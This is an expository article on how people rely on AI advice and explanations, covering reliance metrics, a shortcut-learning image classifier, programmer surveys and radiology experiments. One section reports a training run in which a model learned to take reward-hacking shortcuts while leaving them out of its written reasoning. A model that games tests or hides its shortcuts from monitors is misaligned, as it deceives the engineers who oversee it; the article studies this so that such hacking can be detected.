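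Suppose the same counts come from programmers reviewing code. Their company's automated tests catch most faulty changes with little effort, so following wrong advice causes a loss of 1 unit. Rejecting right advice throws away good work, a loss of 3 units. The explanation reduces the total loss from 21 units to 15, so the programmers should have it.

A real clinic would need to distinguish harms more finely than this. A doctor who rejects a correct alarm sends a sick patient home, so the harm depends on the patient's condition as well as on whether the advice was right.

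Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using the F-score, a standard statistic that can give the two kinds of mistake different weights. F0.5, which gives more weight to following wrong advice, falls from 0.936 to 0.921 when the reader in the example gets the explanation. F1, which weights both mistakes equally, rises slightly, from 0.939 to 0.941.

### The condition for an explanation to help

An explanation can change both *r* and *s*. Call the rise in *r* the gain and the fall in *s* the loss. Subtracting joint accuracy without the explanation from joint accuracy with it leaves a × gain − (1 − a) × loss. The explanation therefore improves accuracy only if:

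a × gain > (1 − a) × loss

In the example, the gain is 3.3 percentage points (from 85 of 90 to 88 of 90) and the loss is 30 points (from 4 of 10 to 1 of 10). Multiplying 3.3 by 0.9 and 30 by 0.1 gives 3 points on each side, so accuracy stays the same. When one mistake does more harm than the other, the left side should be multiplied by the harm of rejecting right advice and the right side by the harm of following wrong advice.

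The more accurate the system, the more over-reliance an explanation can cause without making people's decisions less accurate overall. If the program were right only 60% of the time, the same gain and loss would mean 10 fewer correct decisions per 100. An explanation that is harmless overall could therefore harm patients for whom the program works badly. People may also change how they rely on a system as its accuracy changes, so *r* and *s* need measuring again after a major update.

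Ideally, an explanation would help people catch mistakes, raising *s* as well as *r*. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations with two ways of presenting AI advice. The explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one and 3.8 with the other. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, and the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment gives no evidence that the explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

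### Measures that use the person's first answer

The over-reliance rate has a weakness of its own. It treats a reader whom the program talked out of a correct diagnosis the same as one who would have made the mistake anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, separate these readers by asking each person for an answer before and after the advice. They leave out cases where the first answer matched the advice, since nobody can tell whether the person then relied on the system or on themselves. They calculate two rates from the remaining cases:

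- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer, out of those where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer, out of those where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong.

To apply them to the example, suppose the reader's first answer was right in 80 of the 90 cases the program got right, and in 6 of the 10 it got wrong. Suppose also that the reader never changed an answer that matched the program's.

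| Measure | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 5 of 10 (50%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |
| RSR | 4 of 6 (67%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |
| Over-reliance, counting all wrong advice | 6 of 10 (60%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Over-reliance, counting only cases where the reader was right at first | 2 of 6 (33%) | 5 of 6 (83%) |
| Accuracy when the first answer and the advice differed | 9 of 16 (56%) | 9 of 16 (56%) |

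The same reader has an over-reliance rate of 60% or 33%, depending on which cases the calculation includes. Raees and Papangelis found 10 studies that used one approach and 10 that used the other, so over-reliance rates from different papers are often not comparable. The other two studies they reviewed used a "dominance" view, which keeps all cases and classifies the AI's influence as beneficial or detrimental.

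The last measure in the table appears alongside RAIR and RSR in recent experiments such as *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). On its own, it would not show the effect of the explanation in this example, just as overall accuracy did not.

Schemmer and colleagues also show that to do better than the system alone, a person has to reject more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Without the explanation, the reader in the example rejects 4 wrong answers and 5 right ones. With it, the reader rejects 1 wrong answer and 2 right ones, so the program alone would do better either way.

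They tested their measures on 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw an AI system's verdict on each review, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had most influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. RSR did not differ reliably, at 71.9% without the highlighting and 69.5% with it. Average trust was also similar in the two groups, at 4.45 and 4.40 out of 7, so a trust questionnaire alone would not have detected the change in behaviour.

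People who reported more trust had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR. They accepted the system's advice more often whether it was right or wrong, so their trust did not reflect an ability to tell the difference.

Some explanations seem to produce the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations based only on features of the case, but a lower RSR than no explanation at all.

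### Later refinements

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) borrows a method from signal detection theory, which studies how well people tell a signal from noise. Following correct advice is a hit, and following incorrect advice is a false alarm. Researchers can use the rates of hits and false alarms to calculate how well a person distinguishes good advice from bad, separately from their general tendency to accept advice.

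In the example, the explanation raises the hit rate from 94% to 98% and the false-alarm rate from 60% to 90%. The reader accepts more of the system's advice but is worse at telling correct advice from incorrect, so d′, the standard index of discrimination, falls from 1.34 to 0.73. Accepting more advice is not always a fault, since a person who is less accurate than the system usually does better by leaning towards its advice.

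Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Suppose a program is right about 95% of films of a certain kind, and a doctor who knows this follows it on one of the other 5%. The doctor had good reason to follow it but was unlucky. Guo, Wu and colleagues define reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI when the two disagree, and compare it with what a perfectly rational person would do with the same information.

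The usual definition can also make under-reliance look like over-reliance. Without the explanation, the reader in the example follows 6 wrong answers and rejects 5 right ones, which looks mainly like over-reliance. But the program was right in 10 of the 16 cases where it disagreed with the reader's first answer. If the reader could not tell which 10, the best policy would have been to follow the program every time and get 90 right, and by that standard the reader relied on it too little.

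Guo and colleagues divide the performance that people lose into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the system too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people how often the system is right may reduce reliance loss if they have misjudged its accuracy. If they know its accuracy but follow it in the wrong cases, they may need a better display of the evidence, or a step that makes them think before accepting an answer.

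### Common design faults

Many experiments don't produce the data needed to calculate these measures. The most basic fault is including too few wrong outputs. With ten wrong outputs, a single decision changes the over-reliance rate by 10 percentage points, and Gao and colleagues included no wrong outputs.

Small samples can also make people look better than they are. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine a system that is right in 7 of 10 cases and a person who follows 7 of its answers at random. That person will be more accurate than the system 18.3% of the time.

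Researchers can include more wrong answers on purpose. Schemmer and colleagues chose reviews so that half of the advice was wrong, although their system was normally 86% accurate. This gives a better estimate of *s*, but people's accuracy in such an experiment does not predict their accuracy in ordinary use. Researchers should measure *r* and *s* separately and put the system's real accuracy into the formula. This calculation still assumes that people would behave the same way if mistakes were rarer.

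A study needs a condition in which people work alone to show whether the advice helped. In the hotel experiment, people who saw the verdicts without highlighting were correct 55.5% of the time before the advice and 53.9% after it.

Asking people for an answer before they see the AI's advice provides this comparison, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used such a design. But people who have committed to an answer may be more reluctant to change it. Schemmer and colleagues think this reluctance may have lowered RAIR in their experiment. In many workplaces, people see the advice from the start, so a separate group that never sees it may give a fairer comparison.

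Experiments also need a condition with advice but no explanation. The reader in the example would get 86 cases right alone and 89 with the program's advice and explanation. A researcher who compared only those two numbers would credit the explanation with three extra correct decisions, although the reader would also get 89 right with the advice alone.

The results are limited as evidence about professionals because 20 of the 22 studies used novices. Seven of the 22 simulated the AI system instead of using a real one. At least eight of Gao and colleagues' 34 participants were students. A student may know too little to notice a mistake that would be obvious to a specialist, and does not have to answer for the result. A specialist may also be more confident and reject more good advice, so it is hard to predict which way the results would change with specialists. Hospitals need experiments with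 radiologists themselves to learn how they will behave.

Researchers have paid less attention to under-reliance than to over-reliance. Of the 22 studies, 13 reported an over-reliance rate and only eight reported an under-reliance rate, although some measured part of under-reliance through RAIR. A study that measures only over-reliance cannot show whether an explanation is useful overall, because it leaves out the benefit of helping people accept correct advice they would otherwise have rejected.

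## Engineers who build AI systems or write code with them

Engineers who build a model have to find its faults, predict how it will behave on untested inputs, and decide whether to release it. They need faithful explanations, because a plausible but wrong account of a fault leads to the wrong repair. Engineers who write software with an AI assistant mostly need to know whether the code works, and they can often find out by running it.

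Model builders also want reasons to distrust their own model, provided the reasons are specific enough to act on. An engineer who learns that a model recognises horses by a copyright notice knows what to fix, but cannot work that out from knowing that the model is right 84% of the time.

### A classifier that read the copyright notice

That example is real. Biecek and Samek (2025), in *Model Science*, retell the case of an image classifier that correctly recognised horses by detecting a copyright tag that often appeared in photos of them. Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues, including Samek, had reported it in 2019. The classifier's score did not reveal the problem because the tags appeared in both the training and test photos.

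An engineer investigating such a model would start by making heat maps for some photos it got right. If the colour lies over the tag in the corner and hardly touches the horse, the engineer has reason to suspect that the model relies on the tag, but the heat map could be misleading. Some methods colour text and sharp edges in almost any image, whatever the model has learned. The tagged photos might all come from one photographer who worked at one riding school, and the model might be recognising the riding school. Or the few photos the engineer opened may be unusual.

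Before believing the heat map, the engineer should therefore make four checks:

1. Run the same heat-map method on a copy of the model with scrambled internal values. If the map looks the same, it cannot be describing what the model learned.
2. Cover the tag and see whether the answer changes. Then cover a patch of the same size elsewhere in the photo, since any strange grey rectangle might confuse the model.
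3. Paste the tag onto photos that contain no horse and see whether the model now finds one.
4. Compare the model's accuracy on all the tagged photos with its accuracy on all the untagged ones.

When Lapuschkin and colleagues removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they added the tag to a picture of a car, it classified the car as a horse. These results are much stronger evidence than the heat map because they show that adding or removing the tag changes the classifier's answer.

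The same checks can help predict how the model will behave on new photos. Suppose an engineer has 500 test photos of horses, 100 of them tagged. The model recognises 98 of the tagged horses and 320 of the 400 untagged ones, a total of 418, or 83.6%. It recognises only 60 of the 100 tagged horses when the tags are covered, but 97 when a different patch of each photo is covered instead. The tag was therefore responsible for about 38 correct answers. On photos from a source that doesn't use tags, the engineer should expect about 380 correct answers out of 500, or 76%, and perhaps fewer if those photos differ in other ways.

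The engineer might fix this by cropping the tags out of the training photos and retraining the model. They then have to repeat the whole investigation, because the new model may rely on another shortcut, such as fences or grass.

Some researchers look for shortcuts inside the model instead. Biecek and Samek describe how researchers studying CLIP, a model that links images with text, found that individual components specialise in tasks such as detecting shapes or locating objects. An engineer who finds the component that carries a misleading cue may be able to remove that component's influence without retraining the model.

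To decide whether to release a model, engineers also need to test it on different data. Biecek and Samek rank evaluations by how demanding they are. At level 1, engineers test a model on the data they trained it with, and at level 2 on separate data of the same kind. Level 3 uses data from another period, region or device. At levels 4 and 5, someone looks for inputs that make the model fail, first with limited access to its internal workings and then with full access. The horse classifier could pass at level 2 but would probably fail at level 3, on photos from another source. The engineer could not tell from the lower score why it had failed, so the heat map would still help find the cause.

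### How well engineers read explanations

In a small early experiment, most engineers in training correctly interpreted explanations of a classifier's predictions. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented the LIME method, deliberately built a bad classifier for telling wolves from huskies. They chose training photos in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed some of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier and 12 suggested that it might be using the snow. After the students saw which parts of the photos had influenced the predictions, only 3 still trusted it and 25 mentioned the snow.

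This is the productive kind of distrust, because the students knew what was wrong and not just that something was. But Ribeiro and colleagues had planted a single flaw that anyone could see in a photo, and they knew their method would show it. An engineer at work does not know whether a system has a flaw, and many flaws cannot be seen in an image.

Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues found much worse results in 2020, when they watched 11 data scientists use two popular explanation tools and surveyed 197. The data scientists over-trusted and misused the tools, and few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. One tool, SHAP, divides a prediction among the input variables, so that income might raise a loan applicant's score by 12 points and age lower it by 3. The other used a generalised additive model, a simpler kind of model that adds up a separate effect for each variable and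 can chart each effect.

The result for the additive models is especially discouraging because their charts show exactly how each variable enters the prediction, so any misreading was the reader's mistake, not the result of an unfaithful explanation. The study is six years old and its tools were for tabular data, so it provides little evidence about how engineers handle explanations of language models. It is still a good reason to ask engineers what an explanation means before relying on their judgment that a model is sound.

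Tampered explanations can mislead even a skilled reader. Biecek and Samek mention a type of image classifier that explains its answers by pointing to typical examples. Researchers had regarded it as interpretable by design, but others made subtle changes to the input that led it to explain a picture of a bird with examples of cars. A developer can also alter data or inputs so that an explanation hides a model's bias. An engineer who builds on another company's model should consider this risk, since the supplier may have something to hide.

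### What engineers at news organisations do

Many engineers don't use explainability tools. For *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?*, Kareem, Willemsen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 engineers, data scientists and product owners at nine news organisations, including the BBC, the *LA Times* and *Der Spiegel*. Most of them worked on systems that choose which articles to show a reader. None said their organisation used algorithms designed to explain a model. One product owner thought the engineers "probably use everything" to measure the influence of different variables, but did not know.

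The engineers debugged mostly by hand. One picked a few users and checked what the model had done for them. Another looked at what a user had read before and what the most similar users were reading. A third converted all scores to a scale from 0 to 1 so that colleagues could recognise a high score. This is a very simple form of explanation, but it is useful because a raw score of 3.7 means nothing to someone who doesn't know the range.

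Three of the organisations had internal dashboards, which engineers used mainly to discuss the system with editors. One interviewee described a recommender that linked an article about arson attacks at a New York synagogue to one about Holocaust Memorial Day. The link is easy to explain technically, since the system matched articles by content and both concerned Jewish people. Editors had to point out that the pairing might be inappropriate. With a faithful explanation, the engineers would have known why the system made the link, but they would still have needed someone else to identify it as a fault.

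The usual obstacles were practical. Eight of the 15 interviewees mentioned problems with data or infrastructure, and one said that a four-person data science team had no room for a specialist. Some did want better tools. One doubted that the team could catch every possible fault and would have welcomed a way to do so.

Kareem and colleagues found their interviewees through their own research network and by asking for further contacts, and several were product owners who may not know how their engineers debug. The interviews also cannot show whether explanation tools would have helped, because nobody had seriously tried them. A poor recommendation usually loses a news site a click, while a faulty medical or credit model can do much more harm, so engineers in those fields have less excuse for relying on spot checks.

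### When a model stops mentioning its shortcuts

Engineers who build language models can read the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They check it for signs of reward hacking, which means getting a good mark in training without doing the task properly. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write code that works only for the cases the tests cover. An engineer can catch this if the model's reasoning includes a plan to do it.

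Google's work on its Gemini 4 Argon model shows how easily training can spoil this evidence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning as well. The run was a small one, and no released model came out of it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the measurements. Over the course of the run:

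- words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning;
- signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more frequent;
- the share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

An engineer who only counted suspicious words in the model's reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving, although it was cheating more. If the signs in the solutions reflect the number of hacks fairly well, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start. Hacks the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most hacks would therefore still have left some trace in the reasoning, so reading it carefully would have been worthwhile.

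Some evidence suggests that the penalty caused the change. In a comparable run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the model's thoughts. This supports Google's conclusion, but it is only one comparison between small runs, and it doesn't show how often the released model silently takes shortcuts.

Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The policy makes sense, but here the penalty was added to training by accident, so a developer with such a policy also needs to check that its training runs follow it.

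When a model's reasoning mentions no shortcut, the model may have taken none, or training may have taught it not to mention them. A programmer or a doctor who reads the reasoning as an explanation cannot tell which from the text, however closely they read it. They would have to ask the developer whether training ever put pressure on the reasoning, or check the answer without relying on the reasoning. Google's engineers noticed the hacks that the reasoning left out because they also examined the solutions.

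Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, was better at this than any current model. Nobody knew this when it came out, because the benchmark that measures this ability did not exist yet. When a model has such control, reasoning that shows no problems is weaker evidence that there are none, although the control itself does not show that the model hides anything.

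### Explanations in code review

Programmers who use AI have a simpler problem in principle, because they can test the output, but they still have to decide how much attention to pay to the AI's explanation of it. In the code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues, people reported the most trust when they got the fullest explanation but followed the advice most often when they got a shorter one. Gao and colleagues also recorded how long people took and why they made each decision.

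GPT-4o produced the explanations in two stages. It first wrote 5 to 10 comments on each code change, about 320 words on average, and recommended accepting or rejecting the change. When prompted again, it explained its comments and marked the relevant lines, adding about 470 words. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees that this longer explanation, written after the recommendation, is faithful.

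Participants probably didn't read most of the explanation. With the fullest explanation, they spent an average of 166 seconds on each code change, compared with 148 seconds with the comments alone and 164 seconds with only the recommendation. These differences were not statistically significant. At an ordinary reading speed of about 240 words a minute, the comments and the longer explanation would take well over three minutes to read, before any time spent on the code itself. Participants also had to hover over a highlighted line to see its explanation. The higher trust scores may therefore be partly due to seeing a detailed explanation rather than reading it.

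Gao and colleagues also asked people to give a reason for each decision. Most reasons concerned the code, such as whether it was readable or correct, and only 3.4% referred to the AI. When people saw only the AI's recommendation, nobody mentioned it. Every reason that expressed disagreement with the AI's argument, or uncertainty about it, came from someone who saw the fullest explanation. That fits the suggestion that more detail gives people more to object to.

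Participants who objected were not always right. One found the model's argument plausible but thought it contradicted the model's recommendation to reject a change, and so accepted the change. That was the wrong answer, because all the advice in the experiment was correct. The same careful reading could catch a real mistake when the advice is flawed. To find out which happens more often, Gao and colleagues propose an experiment that combines three levels of explanation with correct and flawed recommendations.

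We won't know whether either explanation helps programmers detect wrong advice until someone tests that. People followed the advice more often with the comments, and reported more trust with the fullest explanation, than they did with the bare recommendation. No other differences were statistically significant. Gao and colleagues also found no consistent sign that different explanations suited people with different jobs or amounts of experience, although with 34 participants they could easily have missed one.

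Another participant followed the model "based mainly on a gut feeling" but added, "I'd like to run the code and test it." Programmers can usually do that at work, so a company that wants them to catch bad suggestions may get more from better tests than from longer explanations.

### Heavy use and low trust

Being able to test code also helps explain why most programmers in Stack Overflow's surveys use AI tools or plan to, even though many distrust the output. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, received 49,009 responses to its 2025 survey. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools in development or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47.1% used them daily. Only 33% trusted the accuracy of the output, while 46% distrusted it, up from 31% in 2024 according to The Letter Two's *Developer Confidence in AI Is Dropping,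 Even as Use Rises* (2025).

It can make sense to use a tool often without trusting it, as long as its output is quick to check. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to write a function by hand. Getting one from an AI tool and testing it takes 10 minutes, and the function works half the time. If it fails, the programmer writes it by hand. The average time is 10 minutes plus half of 60, or 40 minutes, so the tool saves 20 minutes per function on average.

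In general, let *T* be the time needed to do the job by hand, *c* the time needed to get the output and check it, and *p* the probability that it works. Trying the tool first takes *c* + (1 − *p*)*T* on average. This is less than *T* only if:

p > c / T

In the example, *c*/*T* is 10/60, so the tool saves time if it succeeds on more than 17% of attempts. If checking were harder and *c* rose to 50 minutes, the tool would have to succeed on more than 83%. The formula assumes that the check catches every fault and that a failed attempt wastes only the time spent on it.

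Failed attempts can waste more time than that. An engineer interviewed by Kareem and colleagues who had tried debugging with a chatbot said "it took me on so many goose chases". Finding its mistakes took longer than the original problem probably would have taken without it. If getting and checking an answer takes longer than doing the job by hand, *c* is larger than *T*, and even a chatbot that was always right would save no time.

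A programmer who tests every suggestion relies on the tool without trusting it very much, because the tests limit the harm if it is wrong. The 2026 survey asked about trust in a way that allows for this. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives these answers from 14,304 people:

| Trust in the output of AI tools or agents | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify it | 48.0% |
| For many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
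| For low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| For many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the first four rows and concludes that 87% had some level of trust, "a huge increase from 31% last year". (It gives last year's figure as 31%, not 33%.) Most of that increase could come from the change in the question. The 2025 survey asked whether people trusted AI's accuracy, and someone who trusted it only after checking might well have said no. In 2026 the same person would have chosen the first row and been counted in the 87%. These figures therefore don't show how much trust has risen, but they do show that only about one programmer in fifteen trusts AI with important decisions.

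The way programmers use AI is also consistent with the importance of checking. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents do so every day. When developing with AI, 67% generate code in areas they already know and 61% debug, but only 20% use it to deploy, run or repair systems that customers depend on. A programmer can judge familiar code quickly and throw away a bad suggestion, but a mistake in a live system may do damage before anyone notices. Company rules about access may also keep the 20% low.

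Comparisons of usage between years also need care. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the 2026 survey changed its question about using AI and no longer asked whether respondents were professional developers. Respondents also choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own website, blog or email list, so they may be more inclined than programmers in general to check answers against other sources.

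Tests miss some faults. Biecek and Samek cite a 2024 analysis in which more than 35% of the code suggestions from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, contained security weaknesses. Assistants have changed a lot since then, but programmers still face the same difficulty. A function that stores passwords can pass every login test and still store them in a form that a thief could read. The programmer has to know about that danger and test for it separately, or ask someone who does.

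Checking also gets harder as AI tools take on larger jobs. About two-thirds of the AI users in the 2026 survey worked with coding agents, which can change many files and run tests on their own. A thousand-line change takes more effort to read than a ten-line function, so *c* rises, and programmers may be tempted to accept the change without reading it because the tests passed. Google's experience with reward hacking is a reason to be careful, since a model may write code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the programmer wanted. Programmers can reduce this risk by keeping some tests where the agent cannot see or edit them.

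## Radiologists and other professionals who decide with AI advice

A radiologist who doubts an AI diagnosis can look at the image again, compare it with older ones and read the patient's notes, but finding out whether the diagnosis is correct may take a biopsy or a few years of waiting. A programmer can usually check AI-written code much sooner by running it. The radiologist has to decide whether to follow the advice long before the answer is known, and is responsible for the result either way.

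Radiologists have little time to decide. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a 2026 experiment in which breast screening readers spent a median of 25 seconds on a case with no AI marks and 34 seconds on one with four or more.

A radiologist who trusts a program in general must still judge its reading of each film, because its overall accuracy doesn't show which films it got wrong. That judgment requires information specific to the film, such as a shadow the program has misread, a detail in the notes, or an explanation that looks different when the program is wrong. Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, describes the job in a 2026 column, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, as deciding "case by case and woman by woman" whether the program's reading is correct.

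### Help with accepting right advice

Explanations help doctors largely by making them more likely to accept correct advice. In 2022 a team led from Johns Hopkins University asked 220 American physicians to read eight chest X-rays each, with advice attributed to a fictional program called ChestAId. Most of the physicians were still in training. There were 132 radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Radiologists had prepared the advice, which was correct for about three-quarters of the X-rays, and had drawn the explanations by hand.

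Some physicians saw a local explanation, a box around the part of the film that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global one, which told them that the program compares films with typical examples and showed them the example it had matched. The physicians' accuracy was as follows:

| | Box on the film | Typical example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

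The box was clearly better than the typical example when the advice was right. It was slightly worse when the advice was wrong, but that difference could easily be chance. Even if the difference is real, the box leads to more correct diagnoses with any program that is right more than a quarter of the time, because it gains 7.5 points on right advice and loses 2.5 on wrong advice. With a program that is right 75% of the time, the typical example is the better choice only if following wrong advice does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting right advice.

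The physicians also agreed with the advice faster when they saw the box, whether the advice was right or wrong. They did not rate the advice as more useful, so asking them would not have revealed the effect. Everyone in the experiment saw one explanation or the other, so the experiment cannot show whether either is better than a diagnosis with no explanation.

A newer experiment did include a bare diagnosis. In 2026, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported on 101 American radiologists who each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. The cases came from a medical journal's picture quiz, but the radiologists had to write their own diagnosis instead of choosing from a list. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4, in a version from February 2024, in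 one of three formats:

| Format | GPT-4 right | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% | +2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

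The ranges depend on whether the facts in the explanation were correct. For the list, GPT-4 counts as right in the table only if it put the correct diagnosis first. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 80% of cases.

Apart from any benefit of the explanations themselves, the step-by-step format gave radiologists more accurate advice. GPT-4 got one more diagnosis right out of 20 when asked to reason in steps than when asked for a bare answer, and three more than the list's top choice. One extra correct diagnosis could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point lead in accuracy that radiologists who saw the reasoning had over those who saw a bare diagnosis. Three could account for up to 15 points, more than the whole 9.7-point lead over those who saw the list.

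Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this in two ways, with different results. In a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was correct, step-by-step reasoning still outperformed both other formats. They also looked only at cases where GPT-4 was equally right or equally wrong in all three formats. In those cases, the reasoning had no significant advantage. Accuracy was 94.0% with the reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the bare diagnosis and 77.6% without AI. The researchers object that this comparison leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help mattered most. That is fair, but those are also the cases where some radiologists got better advice than others, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the format from the effect of the advice.

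They conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors spot errors. Radiologists followed wrong advice less often with the reasoning than with the list, but about as often as with a bare diagnosis. The cases with wrong advice also differed between formats, and the reasoning format had only four. The list's effect is easier to see, since five named options may look complete and a radiologist may not think of a sixth.

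Nobody checked whether the written reasoning matched how GPT-4 reached its diagnosis. A radiologist can still make some use of it, because it contains claims about the patient. If it mentions enlarged lymph nodes in the chest, the radiologist can look for them on the scan.

### When the advice is wrong

Two recent mammography experiments focused on wrong AI advice. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists at one centre read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: alone, with AI advice, and with advice plus saliency maps. The researchers secretly changed 30% of the program's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to grade suspicion of cancer, which made the advice wrong but still plausible.

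AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists -- and make the error more persuasive* reports that when the radiologists saw the altered advice before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%). With saliency maps, that fell to 32 of 180 (17.8%). On the films with unaltered advice, accuracy rose from 86.2% when the radiologists read alone to 90.1% with advice and maps.

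This is the best result for explanations in any of these experiments, but they may help less in practice. The radiologists saw the saliency maps in the last round, after they had already seen the films twice and the program's advice once. More importantly, the researchers had changed the program's recommendation but apparently not its analysis of the image. If the maps still reflected the original analysis, a radiologist could have noticed that the map and the recommendation did not match. When a program makes its own mistake, the map comes from the same mistaken analysis and may match the wrong answer.

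The other experiment used a program's real mistakes. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 10 readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers first judged 60 cases alone. Six weeks later, they judged the same cases with a program from Lunit, the company whose chest X-ray software the Singapore clinic used. The program marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100 for suspicion. The 60 cases included 14 cancers the program had missed and 14 healthy cases in which it had marked at least one region.

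The readers were experienced, but their median sensitivity on the missed cancers (the share they caught) fell from 71% when they read alone to 39% when they used the program six weeks later. A typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers alone and five or six with the program's help.

Even on cases where the program raised false alarms, readers correctly cleared 39% with its help, compared with 21% when working alone. They may have taken a low score as reassurance, or become less inclined to call women back in general. On one healthy mammogram, where the program's marks had scores of 35 and 10, six of the 10 readers saw something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it.

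The eye tracking suggests that readers searched a little less. On the missed cancers, they fixed their gaze on 0.44 points per second with the program and 0.47 without it. This drop of about 6% looks too small to explain the loss of nearly half the detections. Some readers may have looked at the cancer and decided it was harmless because the program had not marked it. *Automation bias in action* and AuntMinnie disagree about whether the slightly shorter fixations occurred on false alarms or missed cancers, so this detail is weak evidence.

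An earlier eye-tracking experiment, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, involved 12 breast screening radiologists. They spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged and less on the rest of the breast, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*. This saves effort when the flags are right but does harm when the cancer is somewhere else.

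The 71% and the 39% don't estimate what happens in ordinary screening, where few women have cancer and the program misses far fewer than 14 in 60. A clinic that wants to know the net effect on patients needs results from trials of whole screening programmes.

### Why explanations help in some experiments and harm in others

The kind of error explains part of the conflict. A radiologist can inspect a mark or a heat map, and can recognise that a mark on a harmless cyst is a mistake. But if the program overlooks a cancer, the radiologist has nothing on the screen to question. An explanation of why a film is clear would have to cover every place where a cancer might have been, but a heat map shows only the regions that influenced the program.

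Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, offer a more general account. They asked 85 doctors and medical students, trained to read chest X-rays but not specialists in it, to judge 80 films each with advice from a program that was right 70% of the time. For a quarter of the films, participants saw only the advice. For the rest, they saw a saliency map, a written explanation or both. Three radiologists had rated how factually correct each explanation was, separately from the advice, which gives four combinations:

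| | Advice right | Advice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation mostly correct | Convincing | Misleading |
| Explanation mostly incorrect | Confusing | Revealing |

A misleading explanation might correctly describe cloudiness in the left lung but attribute it to bleeding when the patient has an infection. A revealing explanation might point to a region where nothing abnormal is visible, which makes the doctor suspicious of the diagnosis too.

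Averaged over all the films, none of the formats made a significant difference, because the effects cancelled out. Saliency maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points when the quality of the explanation did not match the quality of the advice. When it did match, a map and text together improved accuracy. An explanation therefore helps a doctor to the extent that its quality matches that of the advice, so a developer who improves the explanations without improving the diagnoses may do harm.

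Text alone was the worst format for catching errors. When the advice was wrong, participants were 7.3 points less accurate with text alone than with text and a map, and 6.2 points less accurate than with a map alone. They still liked the text best. They also thought the version with maps was less accurate than the version with text, although the same program produced all the diagnoses.

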